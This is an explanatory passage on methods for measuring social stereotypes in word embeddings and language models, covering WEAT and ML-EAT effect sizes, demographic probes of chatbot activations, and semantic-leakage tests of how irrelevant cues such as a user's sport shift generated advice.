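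A direction can also capture a second attribute that correlates with the first. In American books from the twentieth century, the class direction leaned slightly towards femininity. The ten nouns with the highest class scores in the 1900s included "fragrance", "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which also scored as strongly feminine. If a study finds that a luxury hobby changes a model's answers, the cause could be class, gender or both. The cosine similarity between the class and gender directions gives a first indication of how much they overlap.

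Regression can help separate directions that overlap. Kozlowski and colleagues used it to test whether words associated with education seemed affluent only because they also seemed cultivated. They scored the 50,000 most common words of each decade on education, affluence and cultivation. In the first half of the twentieth century, among words with equal cultivation scores, those that scored higher on education tended to score slightly lower on affluence. By the 1990s, they tended to score clearly higher on affluence. The same analysis could test whether a hobby's class score predicts a model's answers when its gender score is held constant.

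### Analogies and the excluded answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues became best known for a different use of the gender direction. They searched the Google News vectors for pairs of words x and y that complete the analogy "she is to x as he is to y". Each candidate pair received the score

cos(she − he, x − y)

provided that the distance between x and y was at most 1. For vectors of length 1, this means an angle of at most 60 degrees, so the two words have to be fairly similar in meaning.

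Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 pairs that the search produced. At least five workers judged 72 of the pairs, such as "queen" and "king", to be appropriate to gender. At least five judged 29 of the pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon" or "sewing" and "carpentry", to be stereotypes.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot raised the main objection in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020). In the usual analogy task, a program receives three words, such as "man", "doctor" and "woman", and looks for the word closest to doctor − man + woman. Standard programs exclude the three input words from the possible answers, so they cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", even if "doctor" is the closest word.

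An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the cosine between "man" and "woman" is 0.77. The other cosines are as follows:

| Word | With "doctor" | With "man" | With "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| physician | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The vector doctor − man + woman has a length of about 1.19. Its cosine with "doctor" is (1 − 0.32 + 0.30) / 1.19, or 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.67 for "nurse" and 0.63 for "physician". "Doctor" scores highest by a wide margin because subtracting one word and adding a similar one hardly changes the vector. When the program excludes "doctor", it returns "nurse", which looks like a strong stereotype.

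The pair search of Bolukbasi and colleagues has the same limitation for a different reason. If x and y are the same word, x − y is zero and has no direction, so the search can never pair "doctor" with itself. It has to return pairs of different words even if the vectors for most jobs are neutral. The 29 stereotyped pairs out of 150 therefore can't measure how biased the vectors are.

The example also shows that analogies contain some information about gender. "Physician" is closer to "doctor" than "nurse" is, but after the step from "man" to "woman", "nurse" is closer. That change in order comes from gender, although the analogy exaggerates the size of the effect.

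This objection does not apply to projections, which do not depend on any search. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten crowd workers whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The occupations' projections on the she–he direction had a rank correlation of 0.51 with these judgements. Projections from the Google News vectors and from GloVe vectors trained on web pages had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not limited to one training text or program. Projections are a better measure of spillover than analogies, which are best used as illustrations.

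### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and psychologists infer their associations from how quickly they do it. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) sets out WEAT's formulas. WEAT compares two groups of target words, X and Y, with two groups of attribute words, A and B. In a test for spillover, X and Y could be two sets of sports, with female words as A and male words as B.

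Each target word w first receives an association score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

If all vectors have length 1, s(w) is the dot product of w and the vector obtained by subtracting the average B vector from the average A vector. It therefore ranks words exactly as projecting them onto that vector would.

The effect size compares the two target groups:

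d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Finally, a permutation test estimates how likely a difference this large would be by chance. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is larger than the one observed.

Suppose that X contains "softball" and "volleyball", with scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains "boxing" and "hockey", with scores of −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.084, so the effect size is 0.14 / 0.084 = 1.67. With the population standard deviation, which divides by four instead of three, it would be 1.92. Software packages differ in which one they use, so researchers should report which one they used.

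An effect size of 1.67 is weak evidence here because four words can be split into two equal groups in only six ways. The permutation test adds up the scores in each group and subtracts one sum from the other. The six splits give differences of 0.28, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.28. The observed split gives the largest difference, 0.28, so the p-value is one in six, or 0.17. A program that counts only splits with a strictly larger difference would report a p-value of zero, which is badly misleading for such a small test. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words in each group. Sixteen words allow 12,870 equal splits, enough for a convincing result.

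The effect size also doesn't measure how large the underlying differences are. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.67. The standard deviation is calculated over both groups together, so a wider gap between them also increases the denominator. With the population formula, d cannot exceed 2, however far apart the groups are. Reports should therefore give the average scores alongside the effect size.

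A significant WEAT result shows an association only in the vectors. Wolfe and colleagues cite 2020 work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found WEAT scores did not correlate with bias in applications such as deciding which person a pronoun refers to.

### Finding which group drives the result

A WEAT result compares two target groups, so it does not show how either group is associated with the attributes on its own. Wolfe and colleagues designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to measure this. It reports the usual WEAT effect size, a separate effect size for each target group, and the four average cosines from which the effect sizes derive. To test a single group, it shuffles the attribute words instead of the target words.

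They applied it to the ten tests from the original WEAT study, using the same GloVe vectors. The table shows five of them. A positive number for a single group means the group is more closely associated with the first attribute than with the second, and an asterisk marks a significant result. The WEAT result was significant in all five.

| Target groups (X and Y) | Attributes (A and B) | WEAT | X alone | Y alone |
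|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Science and arts | Male and female | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 |

The natural reading of a WEAT result, that X goes with A and Y goes with B, was correct for instruments and weapons and for flowers and insects, but for none of the tests about social groups. Old people's names leaned towards pleasant words almost as much as young people's names did. The link between gender and careers came mainly from female names, which leaned strongly towards family words, while male names did not lean significantly towards either family or career words.

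In the maths and arts test, neither the maths words nor the arts words leaned significantly towards male or female words. The average cosine of the maths words was 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words. For the arts words, it was 0.23 and 0.24. These two gaps of about 0.01 were enough to produce a WEAT effect size of 1.05. There may still be a weak association within each group, since the single-group tests use short lists of attribute words and can easily miss one.

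The distinction also affects how to interpret historical trends. Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on vectors trained on English books from each decade. The WEAT effect size was 0.07 for the 1960s and 1.25 for the 1990s, but in the 1990s neither the maths words nor the arts words leaned significantly towards either gender. Arts words had leaned significantly towards female words in most decades before 1940, so the larger effect size in the 1990s is not good evidence that this old stereotype had returned.

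Researchers can use the separate results to predict which cues will have an effect in a spillover study. If feminine sports lean female but masculine sports are close to neutral, mentioning dance might change a model's advice while mentioning boxing does little. A single effect size for the two groups would hide this difference.

Cosines can be unreliable in newer models. In some, a few very large dimensions make all vectors point in nearly the same direction, so every cosine is high. This shows up in the average cosines in ML-EAT. Some researchers correct it by whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that no direction dominates.

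### Rare words and retraining

A word that appears only a few times in the training text has an unreliable vector. Kozlowski and colleagues excluded words with fewer than 25 occurrences, which removed the name "Shanice" from the vectors trained on recent books. For their historical vectors, they also estimated how much each score depended on the particular text. They divided the text into 20 parts, trained separate vectors on each, and calculated a confidence interval from the spread of the 20 scores. Rare words and words that appear in very different contexts have wide intervals.

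Rarity is a particular problem when it differs between groups. In the GloVe vectors, African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with pleasant and unpleasant words alike. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too few examples of these names to link them with either. European American names had cosines of 0.08 to 0.18 with the same words. The three WEAT tests with these names still gave effect sizes between 1.28 and 1.49. The difference may reflect how much text there was about each group as well as how that text described them. Comparing equally common names would help to separate the two, as rare surnames with no particular status did in Abdullah X's test.

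Results can also change when the text stays the same, because training starts from random values, which depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that standard training can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in other respects. They call this underspecification, and they found that changing only the seed can reveal these differences.

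WEAT results could vary in the same way. Suppose a researcher trained twenty word2vec models that differed only in their random seed, and a result for race was significant in twelve of them. Someone who trained only one of these models could have reported either a significant result or a nonsignificant one.

A single measurement is enough to support a claim about one published set of vectors, because the random seed used to train them is part of the object under study. To claim that a certain kind of text teaches models a racial association, a researcher needs to train several models with different seeds and report the range of results. This takes little compute for word vectors but is usually impractical for large language models. Comparing models from different developers is only a partial substitute because their training texts differ too.

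### Stereotypes that differ by domain

A single direction gives each word one score per attribute, as if the attribute meant the same thing in every domain. In *ADAPTIVE AXES*, Zeng, Jin and Voigt (2024) object that stereotypes of the same group vary between domains. They cite psychological research showing that Americans hold different racial stereotypes about academic ability than about music and sport. If a group has a favourable stereotype in one domain and an unfavourable one in another, the average could be near zero, which would suggest that there is no stereotype.

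They reverse the usual procedure by scoring descriptions of a group on directions such as beautiful–ugly, rather than scoring everyday words on a demographic direction. They take passages that mention the group, hide the group's name, and turn about 20 of the surrounding words into a single vector. If the name were visible, the model's general associations with it would dominate the result. They sort the passages by domain, so the same group can receive different scores in articles about trade and articles about culture.

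General scales may miss what matters in a domain, so Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose 13 more for politics, economics and culture. One runs from political transparency to political opaqueness. To check that the new scales were useful, they measured how much the passages in a domain varied along them, and found more variation than along most general scales. This shows that the new scales capture differences between the passages, but those differences need not be stereotypes.

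They also tested whether a direction is coherent by leaving out one word at a time, rebuilding the direction from the remaining words, and checking whether the missing word falls on the correct side. This test works equally well for demographic directions. They ran it on a standard collection of 723 scales built from groups of adjectives. A scale passed if the words at each end fell on their own side on average. Of the 723 scales, 503 passed with GloVe vectors and 712 passed with the best of the newer models, which turn whole phrases into vectors.

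Removing unsuitable words from the scales gave mixed results. With one of the newer models, 603 of the original scales passed. Keeping only the words that put the two ends furthest apart raised this to 641, while asking a language model to choose the words lowered it to 537. A word list can therefore look sensible to a reader or a language model and still produce a worse direction.

The objection applies most clearly to race. In the survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, the same race direction ordered every pair of music genres correctly but performed close to chance on occupations. Checking it only on music would not have revealed that its scores for jobs were nearly worthless. Researchers who plan to link a hobby to a career therefore need to check the direction against human ratings in both domains. If it fails in one, a low score there is not evidence that the association is absent.

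## Reading the demographics a chatbot infers from indirect cues

Spillover in a chatbot depends on what the model infers about the user, which a word's score on a gender direction doesn't measure. Researchers can measure these inferences with probes trained on messages in which users state their gender, race or class. If users who mention softball without stating their gender score close to users who said they were women, the model has linked the sport to the user's gender.

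### Training the probe

A gender probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The total, w·h + b, is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Logistic regression training finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The weights w form a demographic direction, like those built from word pairs but learned from whole messages.

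Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on four open models: Magistral from France, Qwen3 from China, and GPT-OSS and OLMo2 from the US. They generated 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which the user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). The dialogues cover the combinations evenly, so a probe can't identify gender by detecting class. A quarter of the prompts were translations into ten other languages.

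Each dialogue also mentions another person with different attributes. In one, the user says "I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". Both "poor" and "rich" appear, so a probe can't identify the user's wealth just by detecting these words. The probes also worked when users implied their gender with phrases such as "as a husband", and when a poor user mentioned a rich neighbor who thought the user was wealthy.

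For every dialogue, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). They trained one probe per attribute at each layer and kept the layer that performed best on held-out dialogues, layer 20 of 40 in Magistral and layer 33 of 40 in Qwen. They measured performance by AUC. For gender, this is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen woman's message as more female than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over the three attributes, the AUC was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo, the smallest model. Performance barely declined over five further turns of conversation.

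Such high scores are unsurprising when the user has just stated the demographic attribute, so testing the same probes on indirect cues is more informative.

### Names, jobs and tastes

To test names as an indirect cue, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took common American first names for each gender and common surnames among Black and White Americans, and wrote 25 messages for each name. In Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames.

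They then wrote messages in which the user mentions one of 50 occupations and compared the probe scores with US workforce statistics. The table gives rank correlations.

| Model | Inferred gender and share of women in the job | Inferred class and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender results are strong in all three models. The class results are weaker and less certain. With 50 occupations, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen's 0.396 runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.61. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues) also found that models' gender representations of first names correlate with real statistics, and that these representations shift when a stereotypically male or female occupation appears alongside the name.

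For everyday tastes and possessions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the 59 items from the 2019 survey by Kozlowski and colleagues. The table shows how often GPT-OSS put a pair of items in the same order as the survey respondents did, which is also the measure used for the word vectors.

| Domain | Gender | Race | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 92.3% | 60.0% | 81.8% |
| Occupations | 85.1% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
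| First names | 81.2% | 100% | 64.7% |
| Music | 77.8% | 77.8% | 52.6% |
| Clothing | 77.3% | 73.9% | 51.2% |
| Vehicles | 76.5% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Sports | 75.8% | 80.6% | 71.4% |

GPT-OSS matched the respondents well on the gender associations of food but was close to chance on the class associations of clothing and music. Some of these figures depend on very few pairs. All four models' percentages for food and gender are consistent with a total of 13 pairs, so 92.3% would mean 12 correct.

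The weak domains also differ between models. Magistral ordered 82.9% of the clothing pairs correctly by class, but only 57.6% of the sports pairs by gender. Sports would therefore be a poor cue for a gender test on Magistral, though they work well for Qwen (87.9%). An auditor has to check the probe separately for each model and domain in the test.

### Where the associations come from

The gender that OLMo infers correlates at about 0.8 with the share of women in its training text, which suggests that the inferences come from that text. To measure the share, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti randomly sampled 10 billion tokens of the text, drew a thousand passages for each sport or job, and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person described. GPT-5's labels agreed closely with a human annotator's on 250 passages.

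The match doesn't prove that OLMo learned the associations from this text. Workforce statistics, survey ratings and web pages broadly agree about which jobs lean male, so a model that learned from one source would also match the others. The gender ratios in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, also matched the gender inferred by the other three models, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not verify that those models had trained on that data. To prove that the text was the source, researchers would have to change it and retrain the model, as Chiang and colleagues did with word vectors.

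### Sports in memory and career advice

The career experiment tested whether a user's sport also changes what a model recommends. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti mentioned the sport in a system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message) that imitated ChatGPT's memory feature. The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. The researchers used 200 pairs of jobs and ran each question five times.

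GPT-5's share of male-typed jobs was 82.7% with male-associated sports and 62.5% with female-associated ones, each with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, so it favoured male-typed jobs in both conditions. The experiment had no condition without a sport, so it can't show whether the male-associated sports raised the share, the female-associated ones lowered it, or both.

The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper describes the percentages in two ways. The main text gives them as the share of recommendations that were for male-typed jobs, which makes the gap 20.2 points. The methods section and figure caption give them as the share that were *stereotypical*. In that case, users with female-associated sports got the female-typed job 62.5% of the time and the male-typed job 37.5% of the time, so the gap is 45.2 points. Under either description, the sport moved the advice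 in the stereotypical direction.

This ambiguity matters more for GPT-OSS. When users stated their gender, the figures were 68.1% for men and 61.8% for women. The gap could be 6.3 points, barely above the margin of error, or 29.9 points. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that a sport saved in memory produces as much stereotyping as a stated gender. These figures support that conclusion only weakly, because they are ambiguous and come from a different model than the GPT-5 results.

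GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. An audit that only stated the user's gender would have found almost no stereotyped advice, even though GPT-5 gave a lot of it when a sport was mentioned. Some of this difference may come from the wording, because the question in the memory condition included an instruction to respond with just one job and the paper's example of an explicit request does not.

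Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the reverse direction, from gender to sport. They stored a first name in GPT-OSS's memory and asked it to suggest a sport. The model recommended dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones. They ran each name 50 times but used only ten names, so the result may partly reflect those names.

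### What the steering shows

These recommendations don't show that the gender direction caused the change. GPT-5's activations are not public, so the link between the direction and the model's advice is an inference from other models.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the open models at varying strengths and asked them to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. The guesses shifted from one answer to the other as the strength increased. The directions therefore affect the output when the model is asked to guess about the user's identity.

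They did not steer the answers to the career question, which doesn't require the model to guess the user's demographics. A model could encode that a user is probably male and ignore this when it compares two jobs. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, give a reason to distinguish encoding a demographic guess from using it. They switched off selected internal features in Gemma, a Google model, which reduced stereotyped links between groups and professions while the model remained just as good at recognising demographics.

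### Defaults and missing categories

A probe with two categories has to place every user in one of them, even if the message contains no relevant information. The forum post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* describes what this can look like in a small Llama model:

| Message | Probability of male | Logit towards male |
|---|---|---|
| "As a dad of three" | 99.6% | 5.5 |
| A neutral question | 94% | 2.75 |
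| "As a mum of three" | 50% | 0 |

Compared with the neutral question, "mum" and "dad" shift the logit by the same amount in opposite directions, although the last row alone suggests that the model does not associate "mum" with women. Auditors should therefore report the change in logits from a neutral message as well as the final probability. They also need to know how much an irrelevant edit moves the score. In the same post, adding an emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for a random edit.

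A constant default shifts every occupation equally, so it doesn't change the correlations with workforce data, but it does affect any claim that a model has inferred that a particular user is a man.

One remedy is to give the probe a category for messages that contain no demographic information. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes with this category on short introductions, some of which stated a demographic group. They then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically linked to a group, and to conversations about neutral items such as bread and water. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the Gemma probe labelled 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

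Even the extra category did not remove all defaults. In neutral conversations, the age probes on Gemma and Llama drifted towards labelling the user a child.

The study also covered non-binary users, whom a male–female probe can only misclassify. When non-binary users stated their gender and then discussed stereotypically male or female topics, Gemma's probe labelled them with the stereotyped gender more often than with their own. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their binary categories miss much of human identity. Similarly, a rich–poor probe has no category for middle-class users, and a Black–White probe has none for Asian or Hispanic users.

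### Controls an auditor should add

High probe accuracy may reflect only the wording of the messages. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests for this with a floor, which is the accuracy of a classifier that sees the text but has no access to the language model. Garg applied the test to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), an influential study that trained probes on conversations in which models played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Counts of short sequences of words and letters did about as well as the probes:

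| Attribute | Probe accuracy | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Garg notes that these conversations can't settle whether the model has a representation of its user, because the role-played users revealed their attributes in what they wrote.

The same objection applies to the dialogues that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used for training. The neighbour sentences prevent a classifier from succeeding with single words alone, but one that uses pairs of words could learn that "I'm poor" describes the user. The objection applies much less to their results for names and jobs, because a text-only classifier trained on "I'm a woman" has learned nothing about "plumber" and its accuracy on jobs should be close to chance. Garg found this pattern in probes for whether a statement is true. A text-only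 classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 0.97.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report a text-only floor, and an auditor repeating their study should add one, along with four other controls:

- **Word vectors.** The embedding of "plumber" may lean male before the model has processed the sentence. Training the same probe on embeddings shows how much the later layers add. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* makes a similar comparison for a different task, detecting whether a demographic mention in a prompt is relevant to a decision. Its probes reached an AUC of 0.93, against 0.82 for word counts and about 0.71 for sentence embeddings.
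- **Random labels.** A GPT-OSS activation has more numbers than there were training dialogues, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels on the examples it was trained on. Subtracting the accuracy on random labels, a check that *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced, guards against this. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to do well on this test and more complex probes tend to do badly.
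- **Cues about other people.** "My neighbour is a plumber" should barely move a probe that measures the *user's* gender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran this check with stated attributes but not with jobs or sports. If the score moves as much as it does for "I'm a plumber", the probe is measuring the topic of the conversation.
- **Several kinds of cue.** Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared how cues for the same race changed models' answers. The changes caused by names correlated at about 0.84 with those caused by explicit labels, but the changes caused by dialect correlated at only about 0.49 with those from other cues. A result for names may therefore not hold for other cues.

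### Real conversations

People rarely state their gender, race and class when they talk to a chatbot, and their messages are less stereotyped than test prompts. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on more than 34,000 real conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their own demographics. They kept each person's conversations on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe could not rely on a personal style it had learned in training.

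The probes usually beat guessing in the later layers, but not by much. The best F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups, and around 70 when it chose between two equally common ones, where guessing gives about 50. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the probe finds with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct. Asking a model directly worked no better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

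These results are a strong reason not to assume that chatbots can reliably infer their users' demographics. Some of the difficulty may come from the conversations themselves, since a single chat about the weather may contain almost no information about the user's gender.

Low accuracy also doesn't rule out spillover. The probes on real conversations measure whether the model identifies the user's actual group, while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measure whether a cue moves the model towards the group that people associate with that cue. If a man mentions that he dances and the model encodes him as female because of it, that error is an example of spillover.

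## Measuring leakage from irrelevant words into generated text

A model that links dancing with women does not necessarily write differently to a user who mentions dancing. Researchers check whether it does by running the same prompt with and without that cue and comparing the outputs. They developed this test on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between yellow and school buses, and later applied it to gender.

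### The paired-prompt test

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model continued with "school bus driver". They introduced the term "semantic leakage" for cases like this.

The test uses a concept ("yellow"), a concept prompt that contains it, and a control prompt that leaves it out ("He works as a"). The language model completes both prompts, and an embedding model measures how similar each completion is to the concept. The pair scores 1 if the concept prompt's completion is more similar, 0 if the control prompt's completion is more similar, and 0.5 if they tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs.

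Suppose that in ten pairs, the concept prompt gives the closer completion six times and the more distant one three times, with one tie. The Leak-Rate is

(6 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.65, or 65%

Without leakage, each completion is equally likely to be the closer one, so the Leak-Rate expected by chance is 50%. If a share p of the answers leaked and the rest were coin tosses, the Leak-Rate would be p + (1 − p)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 65% would mean that 30% of the answers leaked, not 65%. Ten pairs are too few to establish even that smaller share, since nine coin tosses give six or more heads about 25% of the time.

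Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 concept prompts and tested 13 GPT and Llama models, with ten completions at each of several levels of randomness. Every model leaked, with Leak-Rates between 61.2% and 85.5%. Some leaks drew on a meaning that the word or phrase didn't have in the prompt. For example, when a prompt said a woman "got cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4 wrote that she stayed at home the next day with an injured ankle.

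The Leak-Rate depends heavily on the embedding program. GPT-4's Leak-Rate was 61.2% with SentenceBERT, which turns each text into one vector; 70.8% with BERTScore, which compares texts word by word; and 84.4% with OpenAI's embeddings. Leak-Rates are comparable only when they come from the same program and the same prompts.

These programs have also learned stereotypes. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) gives the example of a sentence about a carpenter who made a desk for a clerk because the clerk needed one. BERTScore rated a version with "she" for the clerk at 70 out of 100 and a version with "he" at 39. Such a bias can't create leakage by itself, because the same program scores both completions, but it can affect which changes count as leakage. If a mention of dance changed a suggested job from "engineer" to "nurse", the program might rate "nurse" as closer to "dance" because of meaning, gender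 or both, and the Leak-Rate would not show which.

As a check, Gonen and colleagues asked two people who did not know the study's purpose to judge which completion was more closely related to the concept. For the largest Llama 3 model, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the programs. On individual pairs, the two people agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.68) much more than with BERTScore (0.39). The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one pair.

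### Do larger models leak more?

Larger models might leak more because they have learned more associations, or less because they are better at ignoring irrelevant text. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, expected larger models to leak more and tested four sizes of Qwen2.5. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts that began with an unrelated event, such as losing one's keys. The table gives Leak-Rates for the smallest and largest models in each of three comparisons. Model sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

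| Models | Similarity program | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B (Gonen and colleagues) | BERTScore | 66.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B (Gonen and colleagues) | SentenceBERT | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B (Smilga) | BERTScore | 69.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5B to 7B (Smilga) | SentenceBERT | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B (Köprü and colleagues) | SentenceBERT | 83% | 69% |

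The results conflict, and each has a weakness. In Smilga's test, the 3B model had the highest BERTScore result (83.0%), mainly because it repeated words from the prompt. For example, after a sentence about tangerine orange icing, it made the candles tangerine orange too. The smallest models often gave the same continuation whatever the colour in the prompt, which lowers the Leak-Rate but shows only that their answers lack variety. In the comparison by Köprü and colleagues, the 8B model came from a different Llama release than the smaller ones, so size was not the only difference.

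The clearest evidence that leakage increases with model size comes from longer texts. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. A reader model then had to pick which of two stories was written with that word. It did no better than chance on stories from the 3B and 8B Llama models, but was right 84% of the time for the 70B model. For Google's Gemma models, accuracy rose from 59% at 4B to about 84% at 12B and 27B.

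Part of this increase may reflect better reading, because by default each model read its own stories. When Claude Opus 4.6 read DeepSeek's stories instead, it identified the secret word 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

Text length also mattered. With short jokes, accuracy stayed close to chance for every model. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the word could not influence the text. An audit that allows only brief answers may therefore find little leakage in a model that leaks a lot in stories or long advice.

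The effect of further training is somewhat more consistent. Gonen and colleagues found that Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. They suggest this is because instruction training rewards specific answers over generic ones. Köprü and colleagues found the same for some models but not others.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information doesn't reliably help. Köprü and colleagues tried this on a related problem, in which the mood of an irrelevant sentence carries over into the completion. With the instruction, the 8B Llama model's rate of carryover fell from 65% to 60% on one set of prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on another.

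### When the concept belongs to someone else

"He likes yellow" is a fact about the person in question, so a model that answers "school bus driver" may just be building a profile of him and overinterpreting weak evidence. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by attaching the concept to a different person. They put each of 246 concept prompts into three forms:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
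- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

If leakage came only from profiling, it should disappear in the version about Michael. But the Leak-Rate stayed above 50% in all nine models, and in four of them it was higher than when the concept and the question concerned the same person. Four out of nine is about what one would expect if it made no difference whose taste the prompt described. The models tested were four small open ones of 3B to 8B parameters, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None is close in capability to the strongest current models.

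The control prompt in this experiment was only "Michael's favorite food is", with no first sentence, so the Leak-Rate can't separate the effect of koalas from the effect of mentioning any animal. Comparing the completions with those for "Henry likes eagles" would separate the two.

### Walking past a cosmetics store

The second experiment applied the same idea to gender. Chen and colleagues collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, including shops, sports, occupations and academic fields, and confirmed the labels with a score based on WEAT. In the direct condition, a person engaged with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the indirect condition, the person only encountered it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The model then stated the person's likely gender. The control for the indirect condition was "Someone was walking down the street".

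A program sorted the answers into female, male and neutral by looking for words such as "woman" and "he", so this experiment does not depend on embeddings. An audit of 18,240 answers found errors in 0.31%.

Encountering a female-associated concept raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, the shift towards the stereotyped gender was 73% as large in the indirect condition as in the direct one. Chen and colleagues use the term "associative gender bias" for this effect, in which a concept's presence alone in the scene triggers the stereotype.

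Female answers can become more common because male answers become rarer or because neutral ones do. A second measure, the log-odds shift, compares only female with male. Chen and colleagues gave the four base models the first sentence alone and added up the probabilities that the next word would be female ("She" or "Female") or male ("He" or "Male"). The shift is

ln[P(female) / P(male)] with the concept − ln[P(female) / P(male)] in the control

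Suppose the female and male probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4 in the control and 0.3 and 0.3 with the concept. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, so the shift is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. A shift of 0.69 means the odds of a female word relative to a male word have doubled. The shift would be the same if all four probabilities were ten times smaller, so it doesn't measure how often the model uses gendered words.

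For male-associated concepts, Chen and colleagues reversed the sign, so that a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype.

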